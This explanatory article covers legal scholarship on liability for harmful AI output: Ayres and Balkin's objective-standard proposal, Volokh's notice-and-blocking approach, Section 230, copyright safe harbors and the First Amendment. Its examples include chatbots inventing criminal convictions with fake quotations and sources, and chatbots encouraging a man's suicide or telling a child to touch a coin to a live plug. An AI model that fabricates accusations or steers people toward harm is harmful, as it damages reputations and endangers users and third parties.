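# Ayres and Balkin's "risky agents" proposal and the debate over liability for AI output

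## What do Ayres and Balkin propose?

The "risky agents" proposal addresses who should be legally responsible when an artificial intelligence (AI) program harms someone. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, professors at Yale Law School, set it out in a short essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI programs have no intentions, courts should hold the people who build, offer and use them to an objective standard rather than look for intent in the program. An objective standard compares people's conduct with what a reasonable person would do, regardless of what they thought or meant. Ayres and Balkin write mainly about United States law and apply the proposal to defamation and copyright.

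Ayres and Balkin's argument came out in three versions. The draft is dated June 1, 2024, and has fuller footnotes than the final text. The University of Oxford law faculty's blog ran a short version in July, and the University of Chicago Law Review Online published the finished essay on November 27. The substance hardly changed. In all three, Ayres and Balkin write that AI agents, "at least the ones we currently have," lack human-like intentions. The claim is therefore limited to the programs of 2024 and might not apply to later ones. Later writers dispute whether it was true even of the 2024 programs.

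### The missing state of mind

Much of the law makes liability depend on what someone was thinking. Lawyers call the required state of mind mens rea, and it may be purpose, knowledge or recklessness, depending on the rule. Ayres and Balkin point to free speech law, copyright and criminal law as fields where it matters. A program without a state of mind can never meet such a requirement. If none of the people involved had the required state of mind either, nobody is liable for the harm the program causes.

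Their main example is defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Suppose A asks a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, to list the crimes committed by B, who has committed none. The model generates a list anyway, with dates. This is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model generates and presents as fact. In June 2023 Mark Walters sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in a Georgia court over a similar error. ChatGPT had summarized a legal complaint incorrectly, listing Walters as accused of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation.

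If B is a private person, B usually has to prove only negligence, meaning that the publisher failed to take reasonable care. A senator or a film star has to prove actual malice, under Supreme Court cases that began with *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false, and it doesn't require spite.

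On Ayres and Balkin's view, the model that produced the list of crimes knows nothing. The engineers who built it never saw the sentences about B and had no belief about them. So under that rule, a famous B seems to have no case against the company, however sloppy its work was, unless perhaps someone had already told the company about the falsehood.

Ayres and Balkin build their proposal from other areas of law, in which courts don't have to determine anyone's state of mind. One is negligence. Strict liability goes further and makes a defendant pay for harm without proof of fault. Product liability law covers design defects, which courts usually identify by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness and the cost of a safer design. Under the law of principal and agent, a principal is often liable for what an agent does on the principal's behalf. The best-known example is respondeat superior,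 which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

("Agent" in the essay has this legal sense. It does not mean only the kind of AI system that carries out long tasks on its own. A plain chatbot counts.)

Section 230, a statute that protects online services from liability for content that someone else supplied, could also affect any suit over the list of crimes. If a court decided that A, or the people who wrote the training text, had supplied the accusations, the company could escape liability whatever the standard of care. Ayres and Balkin do not discuss Section 230. Their scheme for defamation therefore assumes that the statute does not cover what a model generates, or that Congress will change it. Section 230 does not apply to copyright claims.

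### Two strategies for dealing with an absent intention

Judges cannot directly observe what a person is thinking, and a corporation or partnership has no single mind. Ayres and Balkin identify two ways courts already deal with these problems.

One is ascribed intention, where a court treats an actor as having an intention whether or not the actor had it. The standard example comes from intentional torts, which are civil wrongs committed on purpose, such as battery. Ayres and Balkin cite the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a person who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain is treated as having desired it. Someone who fires into a packed crowd is therefore treated as intending to hit someone, even if they hoped to miss everybody.

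The other way is to apply an objective standard. Negligence law holds everyone to a standard of reasonable care, even people who honestly did their best. In contract law, a party's intention is whatever a reasonable person would have taken it to be, regardless of what the party privately meant. Some standards are stricter than reasonableness, and a fiduciary, such as an investment adviser who must put the client's interests first, owes the highest standard of care.

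Ayres and Balkin want to use both strategies for AI. Where the law requires intention, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts should instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. Where the law already requires at least reasonable care from humans, as with negligence, fiduciary duties and strict liability, the same rule should apply to AI.

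The presumption about intention goes well beyond the precedent they cite for it. The Restatement passage concerns a person who knows that a result is nearly certain, but many foreseeable results are unlikely on any given occasion. Anyone who runs a popular chatbot can foresee that it will eventually defame somebody, even though the chance that any one answer will do so may be tiny. Taken at face value, the presumption would treat each of those rare hallucinations as an intentional falsehood, which would be close to strict liability for libel.

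Ayres and Balkin do not apply their presumption of intention to defamation or copyright. They write that it "makes no sense to ask" whether a model acted with actual malice, and that one cannot argue that a model infringed copyright willfully. A court that applied their presumption could argue that a model did infringe willfully. The essay relies almost entirely on the objective standard and mostly reserves ascribed intention for rules that cannot operate without some kind of intention.

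### Three routes to a human defendant

Nobody can collect damages from a program or usefully punish it, so the standard has to apply to a person or a company. Ayres and Balkin describe three ways to do this.

A person who acts through an AI agent is in the position of a principal and is responsible for what the program does on their behalf. Contract law has long taken this approach. Ayres and Balkin quote a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a binding contract "even if no individual was aware" of what they were doing. A firm is therefore bound if its purchasing software agrees to a bad price.

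Liability can also arise from careless training or supervision. A company can be liable for putting a badly trained program to work, just as an employer can be liable for putting a badly trained worker on the job. The people who designed, programmed or trained the program can be liable on this basis too. For them, Ayres and Balkin think the best analogy is liability for design defects, which weighs a product's risks against its usefulness.

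Finally, a company that hosts a program for others to use has a duty to make it reasonably safe in ordinary circumstances if a reasonable person would know that the program may cause harm. The duty covers foreseeable risks to users and to third parties like B, who may never have used the program.

These routes can lead to different results on the same facts. Under respondeat superior, an employer pays for an employee's negligence even if the employer chose and supervised that employee impeccably. If the analogy carries over to software, a hospital that bought a well-tested program and watched it closely would still pay when the program did something that would count as negligent in a nurse. Under the supervision route, the hospital was careful and so would owe nothing. Ayres and Balkin do not say which route should prevail. They write that the standard "might be" negligence, strict liability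 or the highest care, depending on the job, and for defamation and copyright they settle on reasonable care.

Ayres and Balkin insist that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. A principal cannot escape a contract by claiming not to know what the software was doing. A company that uses a program to give fiduciary advice owes its clients the same utmost care that a human adviser would, including in how it trains and maintains the program.

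The rule sets only a minimum duty, and for some harms the proposal puts AI companies under a heavier duty than human beings. A columnist who gets a senator's record wrong is liable only for actual malice, but a company whose chatbot makes the same mistake would be liable for carelessness. Ayres and Balkin accept this difference because they think the mental-state rules exist to protect human liberty from a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech for fear of liability, and that programs don't feel such fear.

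Ayres and Balkin's proposal rests on the economic idea that companies should "internalize the costs of the risks they impose on society," so that preventing harm becomes cheaper for them than paying for it. They include the decision to use AI at all among the choices the law should regulate in this way.

### Defamation: the model as a defective product

Ayres and Balkin compare a chatbot that libels someone to a defectively designed product, so the question is how the chatbot was designed, not how the statement came to be published. They reject the comparison to a bad journalist, even where the libel concerns a private person and the test is only negligence. The law expects a journalist to research a topic and check sources before publishing, but a language model does neither because it is a prediction model that produces text on request.

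An AI system is often the work of several companies. One may train a foundation model, a general-purpose system that others build on. Another may fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower use, and a third may sell access to the public. Ayres and Balkin compare these companies to the firms that together make a consumer product, each with a duty that matches its part in the work. They do not say how a court should divide the damages among the companies.

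Designers have more specific duties. They must take reasonable care in choosing the material for both stages of training, build in algorithms that detect and filter potentially harmful output, test thoroughly, and keep updating the system as new problems turn up. They must also warn users when a model has an elevated risk of defaming people, either because its output is especially likely to be false or because it would be especially damaging if false. As with a power tool, a warning does not excuse a careless design. Designers are also responsible for foreseeable misuse, since any reasonable designer knows that some users will try to get defamatory material out of the system. Ayres and Balkin note that ChatGPT already had a restriction on prompts meant to harm someone's reputation, which suggests that such precautions are feasible.

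Under these rules B would need to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. For instance, it may never have tested how its model answers questions about named people's criminal records, or it may have had no filter for accusations of crime. B would no longer need to find a person who knew the list of crimes was false. That is easier than proving actual malice, but still hard. A company that took every reasonable precaution would owe B nothing for a hallucination that occurred anyway. The essay gives no figure for how many hallucinations a design may produce before it counts as unreasonable, so judges and juries would have to decide case by case.

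Ayres and Balkin treat users differently because users do have intentions when they choose their prompts and decide whether to publish the results. If the prompter is an AI program, Ayres and Balkin return to product liability. For human users who publish a model's output, they apply the ordinary rules of defamation. In their view, someone who writes a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, acts with actual malice. Any reasonable person should also know that models hallucinate when asked for damaging material, so users must take care in writing prompts and in deciding what to pass on, including taking reasonable steps to verify it. Ayres and Balkin expect that models may one day hallucinate rarely enough for users to reasonably rely on them, but in 2024 they thought such reliance unwarranted.

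This last duty is in tension with the actual malice standard. Ayres and Balkin say that users must not spread material that they "reasonably should know" is false, which is a negligence standard. If the target is a senator, existing law protects a publisher who was merely careless, and they do not say whether a user who pastes a chatbot's claim into a post keeps that protection. Their reference to "ordinary rules" suggests that the user does, but the duty to verify suggests otherwise, unless skipping the check is so careless that it amounts to recklessness.

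### Copyright: a safe harbor for companies that filter

The proposal also matters for copyright, although infringement does not require intent. Ayres and Balkin's draft cites the litigation over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord," in which a federal appeals court held that unconscious copying is still copying. But intent affects damages and liability for other people's infringement. Willful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages to $150,000 per work, and a defendant who deliberately induces others to infringe is liable for their infringement. A model can neither infringe willfully nor deliberately induce infringement if it has no intentions, so Ayres and Balkin again ask whether the humans behind it acted reasonably.

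Ayres and Balkin first consider having AI companies license the work they train on, perhaps through a collective body like ASCAP, which licenses music on behalf of many songwriters. They doubt that this would be enough. Collective licensing works best where a few large owners hold most of the rights, but training data includes work by countless small producers and untraceable authors. Large owners may be reluctant to license their work to systems that can produce endless competition for their own catalogs. And companies that already hold licenses to their users' data may not want to share it with rivals.

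Events since then fit this fairly well. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta tried to license books but found that individual authors generally held the necessary rights and that no organization existed to license them collectively. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents rightsholders, argues in a court brief that robust licensing markets exist, but most of the deals it lists involve big owners such as Universal Music, Getty Images and the Associated Press.

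The remaining defense is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the original's market. A "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or character, is more likely to qualify. Ayres and Balkin object that the doctrine compares one new work with one original. A program that can recombine any number of elements from its training data produces endless new works, and no court could make the comparison for each of them. Ayres and Balkin are concerned with the total risk of infringement and whether it weakens the incentive for human beings to create.

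So they propose a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability if it takes specified precautions. A court would ask whether the company had put enough effort into reducing the risk of infringement, and if it had, "its practices constitute fair use." The precautions might include:

- output filters that block text or images that copy large chunks of the training material or come out substantially similar to it;
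- input filters that check prompts for unlicensed works from the training set, a growing concern in 2024 because users of Anthropic's Claude could already paste in documents of 75,000 words;
- a duty to update the filters and remove content when a copyright owner asks, modeled on the takedown rules for websites in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

These measures don't have to work perfectly. Ayres and Balkin think they are practical because YouTube already matches uploaded videos against copyrighted ones, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an option to block suggestions that match public code, and AI developers necessarily have access to the works they trained on.

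Ayres and Balkin cite as a precedent the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. By their account, it would drop the state-of-mind requirement for securities violations and impose strict liability unless the person "took reasonable steps to prevent" the violation. Their copyright scheme differs from their defamation scheme in who has the burden of proof, which could decide cases. A defamation plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless, but because fair use is a defense, a company sued for copyright infringement would have to prove that it was careful.

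Ayres and Balkin describe the safe harbor inconsistently. At one point they make reasonable precautions a condition of fair use, which would keep the four factors and add a requirement. A few lines later they treat the precautions as sufficient, which seems to make the four factors unnecessary.

That difference matters under recent rulings. Output filters helped the developer somewhat in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) ties the absence of any alleged infringing output to the filtering software around Claude. In the Meta case, the company benefited because its model could reproduce only small snippets of the plaintiffs' books. But the judge in that case also thought that flooding the market with competing works could defeat fair use, and a filter against copying does not block competing works that contain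 no copied text. In September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) rejected fair use for a legal search tool that returned only passages from uncopyrighted judicial opinions. The tool's maker lost because it had used a rival's copyrighted summaries to train a direct competitor, even though the output contained nothing to filter.

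## How does the proposal compare with other accounts of false and harmful AI speech?

Two 2023 articles in the *Journal of Free Speech Law* had already addressed chatbots that falsely accuse people of crimes. In *Large Libel Models*, Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar then teaching law at UCLA, examined how far existing defamation law applies to such output. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, by computer scientists Peter Henderson and Tatsunori Hashimoto and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, covered crime and death as well as defamation.

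Ayres and Balkin's published essay cites neither article, but Henderson and colleagues thank both Balkin and Volokh for comments on a draft. They also end with a recommendation very close to the one Ayres and Balkin made a year later, so the idea of an objective standard for AI defamation predates the 2024 essay.

### Invented quotations and the limits of disclaimers

In March 2023 Volokh asked ChatGPT-3.5 what a man he calls R.R. had been accused of, and he posted the exchange on his group blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, under the title *Large Libel Models*. Volokh and a coauthor had already publicly accused R.R. of arranging a scheme to obtain court orders by fraud and so hide online criticism of his clients. The model described that scheme but added that R.R. had pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. When Volokh asked for the source, the next answer gave the date of the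 plea as 2018 and added a count of aggravated identity theft. Later answers included quotations attributed to the Guardian, the Washington Post and Reuters, and then a longer passage attributed to Reuters that gave R.R.'s age and a sentencing date. Volokh searched for the quotations and for any record of a prosecution and found neither.

ChatGPT-4 did not repeat the story about R.R., but when Volokh asked it for newspaper articles about at least six real crimes by real law professors, at least four of the six items it listed seemed to be bogus. These were a few queries typed by hand, and the same question could get a different answer on another day, so they show that the models of early 2023 made such errors but not how often.

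Companies warned their users about such errors, but Volokh argues in a later post on The Volokh Conspiracy that the warnings don't prevent liability. A user who accepts a disclaimer may waive their own rights, but not those of the person the chatbot libels. A newspaper can't escape a suit by adding "though be warned that this might be inaccurate" to a report that John Smith is a child molester. A person who repeats a rumor is generally liable even if they say it is only a rumor. Labeling the text as fiction may prevent liability, but companies sell chatbots as mostly reliable sources of fact.

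Henderson and colleagues mostly agree. In their view, a disclaimer helps the company only if it leads the user to understand that the output is untrue, and OpenAI was advertising ChatGPT in app stores as a source of "Instant Answers." They add that an effective warning may weaken the legal position of a user who repeats the accusation, since that user knew it might be false.

### Does Section 230 cover what a model generates?

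A court would have to decide whether Section 230 makes the company immune before it considered fault. The statute covers only information "provided by another information content provider." In *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, Volokh argues that a company whose program makes an accusation out of text that contained no such accusation has provided the information itself. Similarly, a blogger is immune for reposting someone else's paragraph, but not for writing a new libel by taking each word from a different web page. Volokh also points out that Section 230 normally leaves the victim able to sue whoever wrote the original post. If it covered accusations invented by a model, the victim might have nobody to sue. Volokh would leave room for immunity where the program accurately restates what a source contains.

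Jess Miers took the other side in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), disagreeing openly with the two members of Congress who wrote the statute. Both 2023 articles cite her. Henderson and colleagues think a flat yes or no is wrong, because the answer depends on how the company built the system:

- A plain pretrained model, which imitates patterns in its training text, probably gets no immunity for the new content it generates. Where it reproduces training text or the user's own words, the company has a better argument.
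- A system that can only quote existing pages looks like a search engine, so courts would probably protect it. But suppose a user asks what to do during a seizure and the system quotes the "Do Not Do This" part of a medical page. The words are someone else's, and the harm comes from the way the system used them.
- A system with retrieval, which looks up documents and writes an answer from them, falls somewhere between. It can still add claims that none of the documents contain, and an apparent citation may make those claims more believable.
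- Training on human feedback can point either way. If the company hires people to write model answers, it looks more like a publisher of its own speech. Ratings that users supply without the company's direction are more like third-party content.

This creates a bad incentive, because a company may keep its immunity if it quotes horrific material verbatim but lose it if it trains its model to avoid such material. Systems that only quote also have a weaker fair use defense in copyright, because they depend more heavily on particular works. Henderson and colleagues would ease the problem with a lesser-known part of Section 230, which protects good-faith removal of objectionable content. On their reading, a company that would not otherwise be liable should not become liable for trying to clean up its model's output. They concede that this protection might not cover answers the company wrote itself.

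The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) was still describing Section 230 as a battleground for generative AI in May 2026.

### Volokh: notice for public figures, design for private ones

Volokh accepts the existing rules on fault and asks how a plaintiff could satisfy them. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, an installment of the article's draft, he concedes that nobody at the company is likely to know at the design stage that the model will libel a particular person. But if R.R. writes to the company and points out that the quotations don't exist and that there is no record of a federal case, someone there then knows that the program is communicating a falsehood. Volokh argues that the company meets the actual malice standard if it lets the program continue to do so.

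Volokh calls the resulting system notice-and-blocking. The company keeps a list of assertions it has learned are false. Separate software checks each answer the model generates against the list and removes any match, so the company doesn't need to retrain the model. The software has to recognize paraphrases, and it will sometimes block an innocent mention of R.R. or miss a reworded accusation. Volokh asks only for reasonable steps, and he thinks a company that claims even those are impossible should have to prove it. He thinks a company whose model scores near the 90th percentile on the bar exam can probably check whether an answer links one man's name to an embezzlement conviction.

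Volokh is inclined not to make the company investigate when the model accurately reports what a credible source alleged and the subject says the source is wrong. His clearest cases for the duty are quotations that appear neither in the training data nor anywhere online.

Private figures don't need to give notice, because they usually have to prove only negligence. For these claims, Volokh borrows from design-defect law, as Ayres and Balkin later did, and asks whether the company left out a feasible precaution. His main example is a check that every quotation in the output appears in the training data. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he suggests that if this is infeasible, the program could stop using quotation marks for supposed facts. It could also recheck its accusations before showing them. ChatGPT-4 had told Volokh that a named professor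 faced plagiarism allegations, then withdrew the claim as soon as he asked for more detail, which most users would never have done.

Volokh would also let a jury consider whether the company had thought about the risk. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed hateful content, self-harm and plans for violence, but did not mention libel, defamation or reputation.

He worries that juries may misjudge which designs are feasible, and that OpenAI can afford libel insurance and expert witnesses more easily than a start-up can. In *The First Stab Theory* he considers immunity on the ground that a chatbot's answer is only a starting point for research. He is skeptical, because people often stop at the first answer when little is at stake for them. For example, a patient who reads a false malpractice finding about one doctor picks another doctor, and enough such patients can ruin the first doctor's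 practice.

### Henderson and colleagues: why the mental state should go

Henderson and colleagues start from red teaming, in which researchers try to make a model produce harmful text. They then ask whether the company would be liable for three kinds of output found in these tests.

One is speech integral to criminal conduct, such as a step-by-step manual for a contract killer. A publisher is usually liable only if it meant to help with a specific crime, or at least knew of it. General awareness that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice is probably not enough. They can imagine an exception if a company told its human annotators to reward helpful answers to every request, including criminal ones, though they expect that to be rare.

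AI speech can also lead to injury or death. A Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza, which his widow says encouraged him. Amazon's Alexa once suggested that a ten-year-old try a "challenge" that involved touching a coin to a half-inserted plug. Some courts allow negligence claims for false information that causes physical harm, but others don't. It is also often hard to prove that the words caused a death.

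For defamation, they focus on a distinction that Ayres and Balkin leave out, between knowing that a chatbot libels people in general and knowing that it libels a particular person. Courts applying the actual malice standard have usually required knowledge about the particular claim. A company may therefore be liable if it knows its software keeps generating a specific falsehood, but may not be if it knows only that the software hallucinates. This creates another bad incentive. Correcting a model by hand makes it safer, but the corrections may later be used as evidence that the company knew about the problem, so a company may reduce its legal risk by not looking for errors.

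So in the last part of the article they argue that the law "should get rid of state of mind requirements for defamation" when AI generates the speech. They reject strict liability, which they fear could shut down the industry. A company would be liable only if it had not designed its system with standard practices for reducing false speech, and a safe harbor would protect companies that followed them. The practices might include using human feedback, responding to notice of persistent errors, limiting what a model can say on sensitive subjects such as medicine, and not using a purely generative model as a search engine.

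This is nearly Ayres and Balkin's rule, except for who sets the standard. Ayres and Balkin let judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in defamation cases, and use a safe harbor only for copyright. With a published list of best practices, companies would know in advance what they have to do, but someone would have to keep the list current, and a company that met it would have little legal reason to do more.

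### One invented conviction under three accounts

Suppose that in Ayres and Balkin's example the chatbot tells A that the innocent B was convicted of embezzlement. A believes the answer, and Section 230 does not apply. (Had A asked for a story about an embezzler named B, Henderson and colleagues would see no defamation by the company, because A knows that the result is fiction.)

| | Volokh | Henderson and colleagues | Ayres and Balkin |
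|---|---|---|---|
| B is a public figure; no notice | Probably no liability | Probably none today; under their reform, liability if the company skipped standard precautions | Liability if the design was careless |
| B is a public figure; the company was told | Liability unless it took reasonable steps to block the claim | Possible liability today if it did nothing | Liability if its design or its response was careless |
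| B is a private figure | Liability if the design was negligent | Possible liability for negligent design, though unsettled | Liability if the design was careless |

The private figure's case looks much the same in each column. B's lawyer would look for a precaution the company could have taken, such as a check on accusations of crime, and the company's experts would say it wouldn't have worked or would have ruined the product. Henderson and colleagues are the least confident about the result, because a court might hold the company liable only if it should have foreseen a libel of B in particular, which almost no company could have done.

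The accounts disagree if B is a senator, nobody has complained, and the company never tested its chatbot on questions about named people's crimes. Under Volokh's reading, B still loses, because no one at the company knew or suspected that this statement was false. Ayres and Balkin would let B recover. Henderson and colleagues think B probably loses under current law, call that result troubling, and would change it.

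A court might avoid this problem without any reform. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that judges may ask whether a company was reckless in designing or deploying a model likely to generate falsehoods. They would then be examining the system as a whole rather than the sentence about B, and the result would be closer to Ayres and Balkin's. Henderson and colleagues consider the question unresolved.

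The effect on design may also be smaller than the effect on who wins lawsuits. In a post on the aggregate costs of liability, Volokh observes that a program probably cannot reliably distinguish output about public figures from output about private ones. Precautions meant to protect private people would then cover senators too. He counts this as a cost, since the program may become vaguer about officials. But it also gives a company some reason, even under existing law, to prevent libels of public figures before anyone complains.

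Suppose the senator has written to the company with proof. All three accounts can support liability if the company ignores the letter. If it installs a good filter and a reworded version gets through, Volokh would hold that reasonable blocking is enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation. Ayres and Balkin could still consider the original design careless, and B could claim for harm done before the letter arrived. Henderson and colleagues are more worried about false notices. People have used made-up lawsuits and judgments to get true information removed from the internet, and a senator who really had been convicted could try the same.

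None of the three would give AI companies categorical immunity. All three put responsibility on the people and companies behind the program and treat a negligently designed product as a useful comparison. NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* summarizes a law clinic's brief that likewise opposes blanket immunity and blanket liability, and compares the company's duties to those it owes for its products and agents.

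The accounts differ more on how much engineering a court should have to understand. Henderson and colleagues want legal rules to follow the details of each design, and suggest that a regulator might do this better than a court, perhaps by certifying safeguards before release. Under notice-and-blocking, a court would need to know only what the complainant told the company, what the company did next, and whether a better filter was feasible.

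### Product law, duty and proof of harm

In *Bots Behaving Badly*, an article from the same symposium, Nina Brown proposed product liability either as a separate claim or as a way to assess fault within a defamation suit. Her examples of possible defects, according to Margot Kaminski's 2024 review on the law site Jotwell, include training data full of falsehoods, a preference for sensational content over accurate content, and a failure to test. Ayres and Balkin's list of designers' duties covers much of the same ground. Jane Bambauer's symposium article, *Negligent AI Speech*, deals mainly with physical harm. She asks whether the company owed the victim a duty, since without one a negligence claim fails however careless the company was. There may be no duty if a court compares a chatbot to a book that calls a poisonous mushroom edible, but a demanding one if it compares the chatbot to a doctor.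 Bambauer concludes that existing duty rules could turn out too broad, too narrow, or both at once. Ayres and Balkin skip this question because they assume that anyone who releases a program with foreseeable risks owes a duty to the people it may harm.

The Harvard torts scholar John Goldberg, reviewing Volokh's analysis on Jotwell, found most of it persuasive but thought that AI companies had less to fear than Volokh supposed. An applicant has a strong claim if an employer rejects them because a chatbot falsely said they had committed a crime. Most victims, though, won't know of such a definite harm. They may hear from a friend that a certain question produces a libel, but never learn whether a neighbor or colleague has asked it. They will struggle to prove causation and damages, especially as courts have become less willing to let juries presume harm to reputation. Even if a disclaimer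 doesn't defeat the claim outright, it may make a judge doubt that anyone believed the output.

Goldberg also expects that a few judgments against AI companies could lead Congress to protect them, as it protected internet services in the 1990s. He thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much. Volokh, in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, welcomed the review and reposted its counterpoint. Proving harm would be just as difficult under Ayres and Balkin's proposal. Replacing actual malice with reasonable care would help a senator show that the company was at fault, but the senator might still be unable to show that the invented conviction did any damage.

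## Can the law drop the fault rules that protect speech?

A senator who sues over a chatbot's answer faces a constitutional obstacle as well as the difficulty of proving harm. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed states to hold publishers liable for negligent falsehoods about private people, so the proposal mostly fits existing law for private plaintiffs. But the actual malice rule for public figures comes from the First Amendment, so states can't vary it, as Judge Meghan Adams (2026) points out in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware defamation case. Ayres and Balkin argue that the rule shouldn't cover AI companies. Courts could apply a reasonable care standard to a senator's claim only if they agreed or if the Supreme Court changed the rule.

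### Liberty, and programs that have none

Ayres and Balkin begin with why the law sometimes requires more than carelessness before holding someone liable. In their view, the best justification is human liberty, together with the fear that an objective standard would deter innocent and valuable conduct as well as culpable conduct. A reporter who had to pay for every careless error about a senator might drop accurate stories too. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court accepted some damage to reputations to avoid that.

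Their more recent example is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), on criminal prosecutions for threats. The Supreme Court required the state to prove that the defendant was at least reckless about whether the messages would come across as threatening. (Ayres and Balkin describe the requirement a little more strongly, saying the defendant must have understood the fear the messages were causing.) Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the Court's opinion that a law-abiding speaker might still keep quiet because they are unsure whether a statement is legal, worry that the legal system will get it wrong, or don't want to pay for a lawsuit.

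Ayres and Balkin also argue that today's programs have neither individual autonomy nor political liberty, and that the law can't chill them in the way Kagan describes. So the program has no liberty interest to weigh against the harm to B.

The First Amendment also protects listeners, who in this case are the people reading the AI's output. Courts protect some speech, such as advertising, largely for listeners' sake. Ayres and Balkin reply that the fault standard is generally the same whether a court considers the speaker's rights or the listeners'. A newspaper that libels a senator with actual malice can't escape liability by pointing out that its readers wanted the story. Listeners' interest in a chatbot's answers therefore wouldn't justify a subjective standard.

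This last step is the weakest. The newspaper example shows that listeners can't raise protection above what the speaker gets, but not that protection falls when the speaker has no rights. And if the standard is the same for speakers and listeners, a listener's right to hear the chatbot would seem to include the protection of the actual malice rule, which is the opposite of what Ayres and Balkin want. They add that programs have no subjective intentions to examine, but the company's employees do, and courts examine employees' states of mind whenever a public figure sues a newspaper.

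### The people who can be chilled

The claim that nobody is chilled also has a problem. Ayres and Balkin insist elsewhere in the essay that human beings "are always the real parties in interest" when the law regulates AI. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since reasoned similarly about the federal hacking law. It ruled in the summer of 2026 that a person does the "accessing" under that law and the AI agent doesn't, though Techdirt notes that it is hard to work out which person. If people bear the liability, it hardly matters that the program feels no fear. Kagan's reasons why speakers stay silent apply almost unchanged to a company. Its lawyers can't know how many hallucinations a jury will call reasonable, they may expect juries to make mistakes, and the company will pay for experts even in the cases it wins.

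Ayres and Balkin address this question only briefly. They want a framework that adapts to new technology "without chilling useful innovations," and they think negligence is flexible enough to provide one. They consider the effect on products but not the loss of true statements that a cautious product would no longer produce.

Volokh describes that loss in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. Companies would tend to limit what their programs generate about named people, and users would lose accurate information along with the false. The effect would be broader than when a nervous reporter withholds one story, because a chatbot with a crude filter on names and crimes withholds the answer from everyone who asks, including voters asking about a senator who really was convicted.

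He also doubts that *Gertz* settles the question even for private plaintiffs. The Court said in that case that false statements of fact have no constitutional value, but it was judging how much negligence suits over individual stories would chill the press. A reporter can reduce the risk by checking a story more carefully, and can write about an obvious public official without fear of a negligence suit. A company whose program answers questions about everybody may be unable to do either. Volokh therefore thinks the First Amendment might limit some claims of negligent design, especially those that demand more than simple precautions such as checking quotations and web addresses. He considers a rule that would confine negligent-design suits to physical injury and property damage, on the theory that a car crash is a more serious harm than a ruined reputation. That rule would bar negligent-design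 suits by defamed private plaintiffs, which had looked like the safest part of Ayres and Balkin's proposal.

Volokh calls this "a hard call" and also gives the opposing argument. Justice Byron White once observed that businesses outside publishing must pay for the damage they do as a cost of doing business. Volokh thinks it is reasonable to ask the same of AI companies, whether or not it is fair to ask it of the press.

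Balkin has another possible reply. In a 2023 article, which Volokh cites in another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Balkin argued that the law should treat AI output more like commercial advertising. The Supreme Court gives advertising less protection partly because it is hard to chill, since companies need it to make money. A company that sells answers likewise has a strong reason to keep giving them. But hardly any of a chatbot's revenue depends on questions about one senator's legal troubles, so a company could drop that subject and lose very little money. The Court also reasoned that advertisers can easily verify claims about their own products, which is not true of an AI company and what its model generates about strangers.

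How much true speech would be lost depends on the precaution. Checking that a quotation exists before displaying it would remove very little of value, while a ban on mentioning anyone's criminal record would remove a lot. Under the design-defect test, a court could weigh this loss and find that a filter that blocks too many true answers is not a reasonable precaution. Defenders of *Sullivan* would answer that the rule exists because juries can't be trusted to do that weighing when faced with an injured plaintiff and a large defendant.

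This argument does not apply to users who publish what a chatbot generated. They have political liberty and can be frightened into silence, so if Ayres and Balkin mean their duty to verify to cover posts about public figures, it needs a different justification.

### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

The dispute about chilling rests on a more basic one about whether the First Amendment protects AI output at all. Volokh agrees with Ayres and Balkin that a program has no self to express, but he thinks its output is still protected because of the people who create the program and the people who use it.

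Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, relies on AI companies' right to speak and on users' rights to listen and to speak. AI companies choose training data, fine-tune their models and add safeguards, much as a newspaper's owners set its editorial direction. But in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, four justices questioned whether decisions that a company hands over to an AI tool are still its own expression. Volokh puts more weight on users' right to listen. American readers have a right to receive foreign propaganda, corporate speech and the works of Aristotle, even where the author has no constitutional rights. A state law barring chatbots from criticizing the government would likewise interfere with readers' rights. People also use chatbots to prepare their own speech, and courts already protect tools for doing that, such as the cameras bystanders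 use to record the police.

On this view, a chatbot's answer has the same protection as a newspaper article, with the same exceptions. One exception is defamation, which keeps its usual fault requirements, so the senator would have to prove actual malice.

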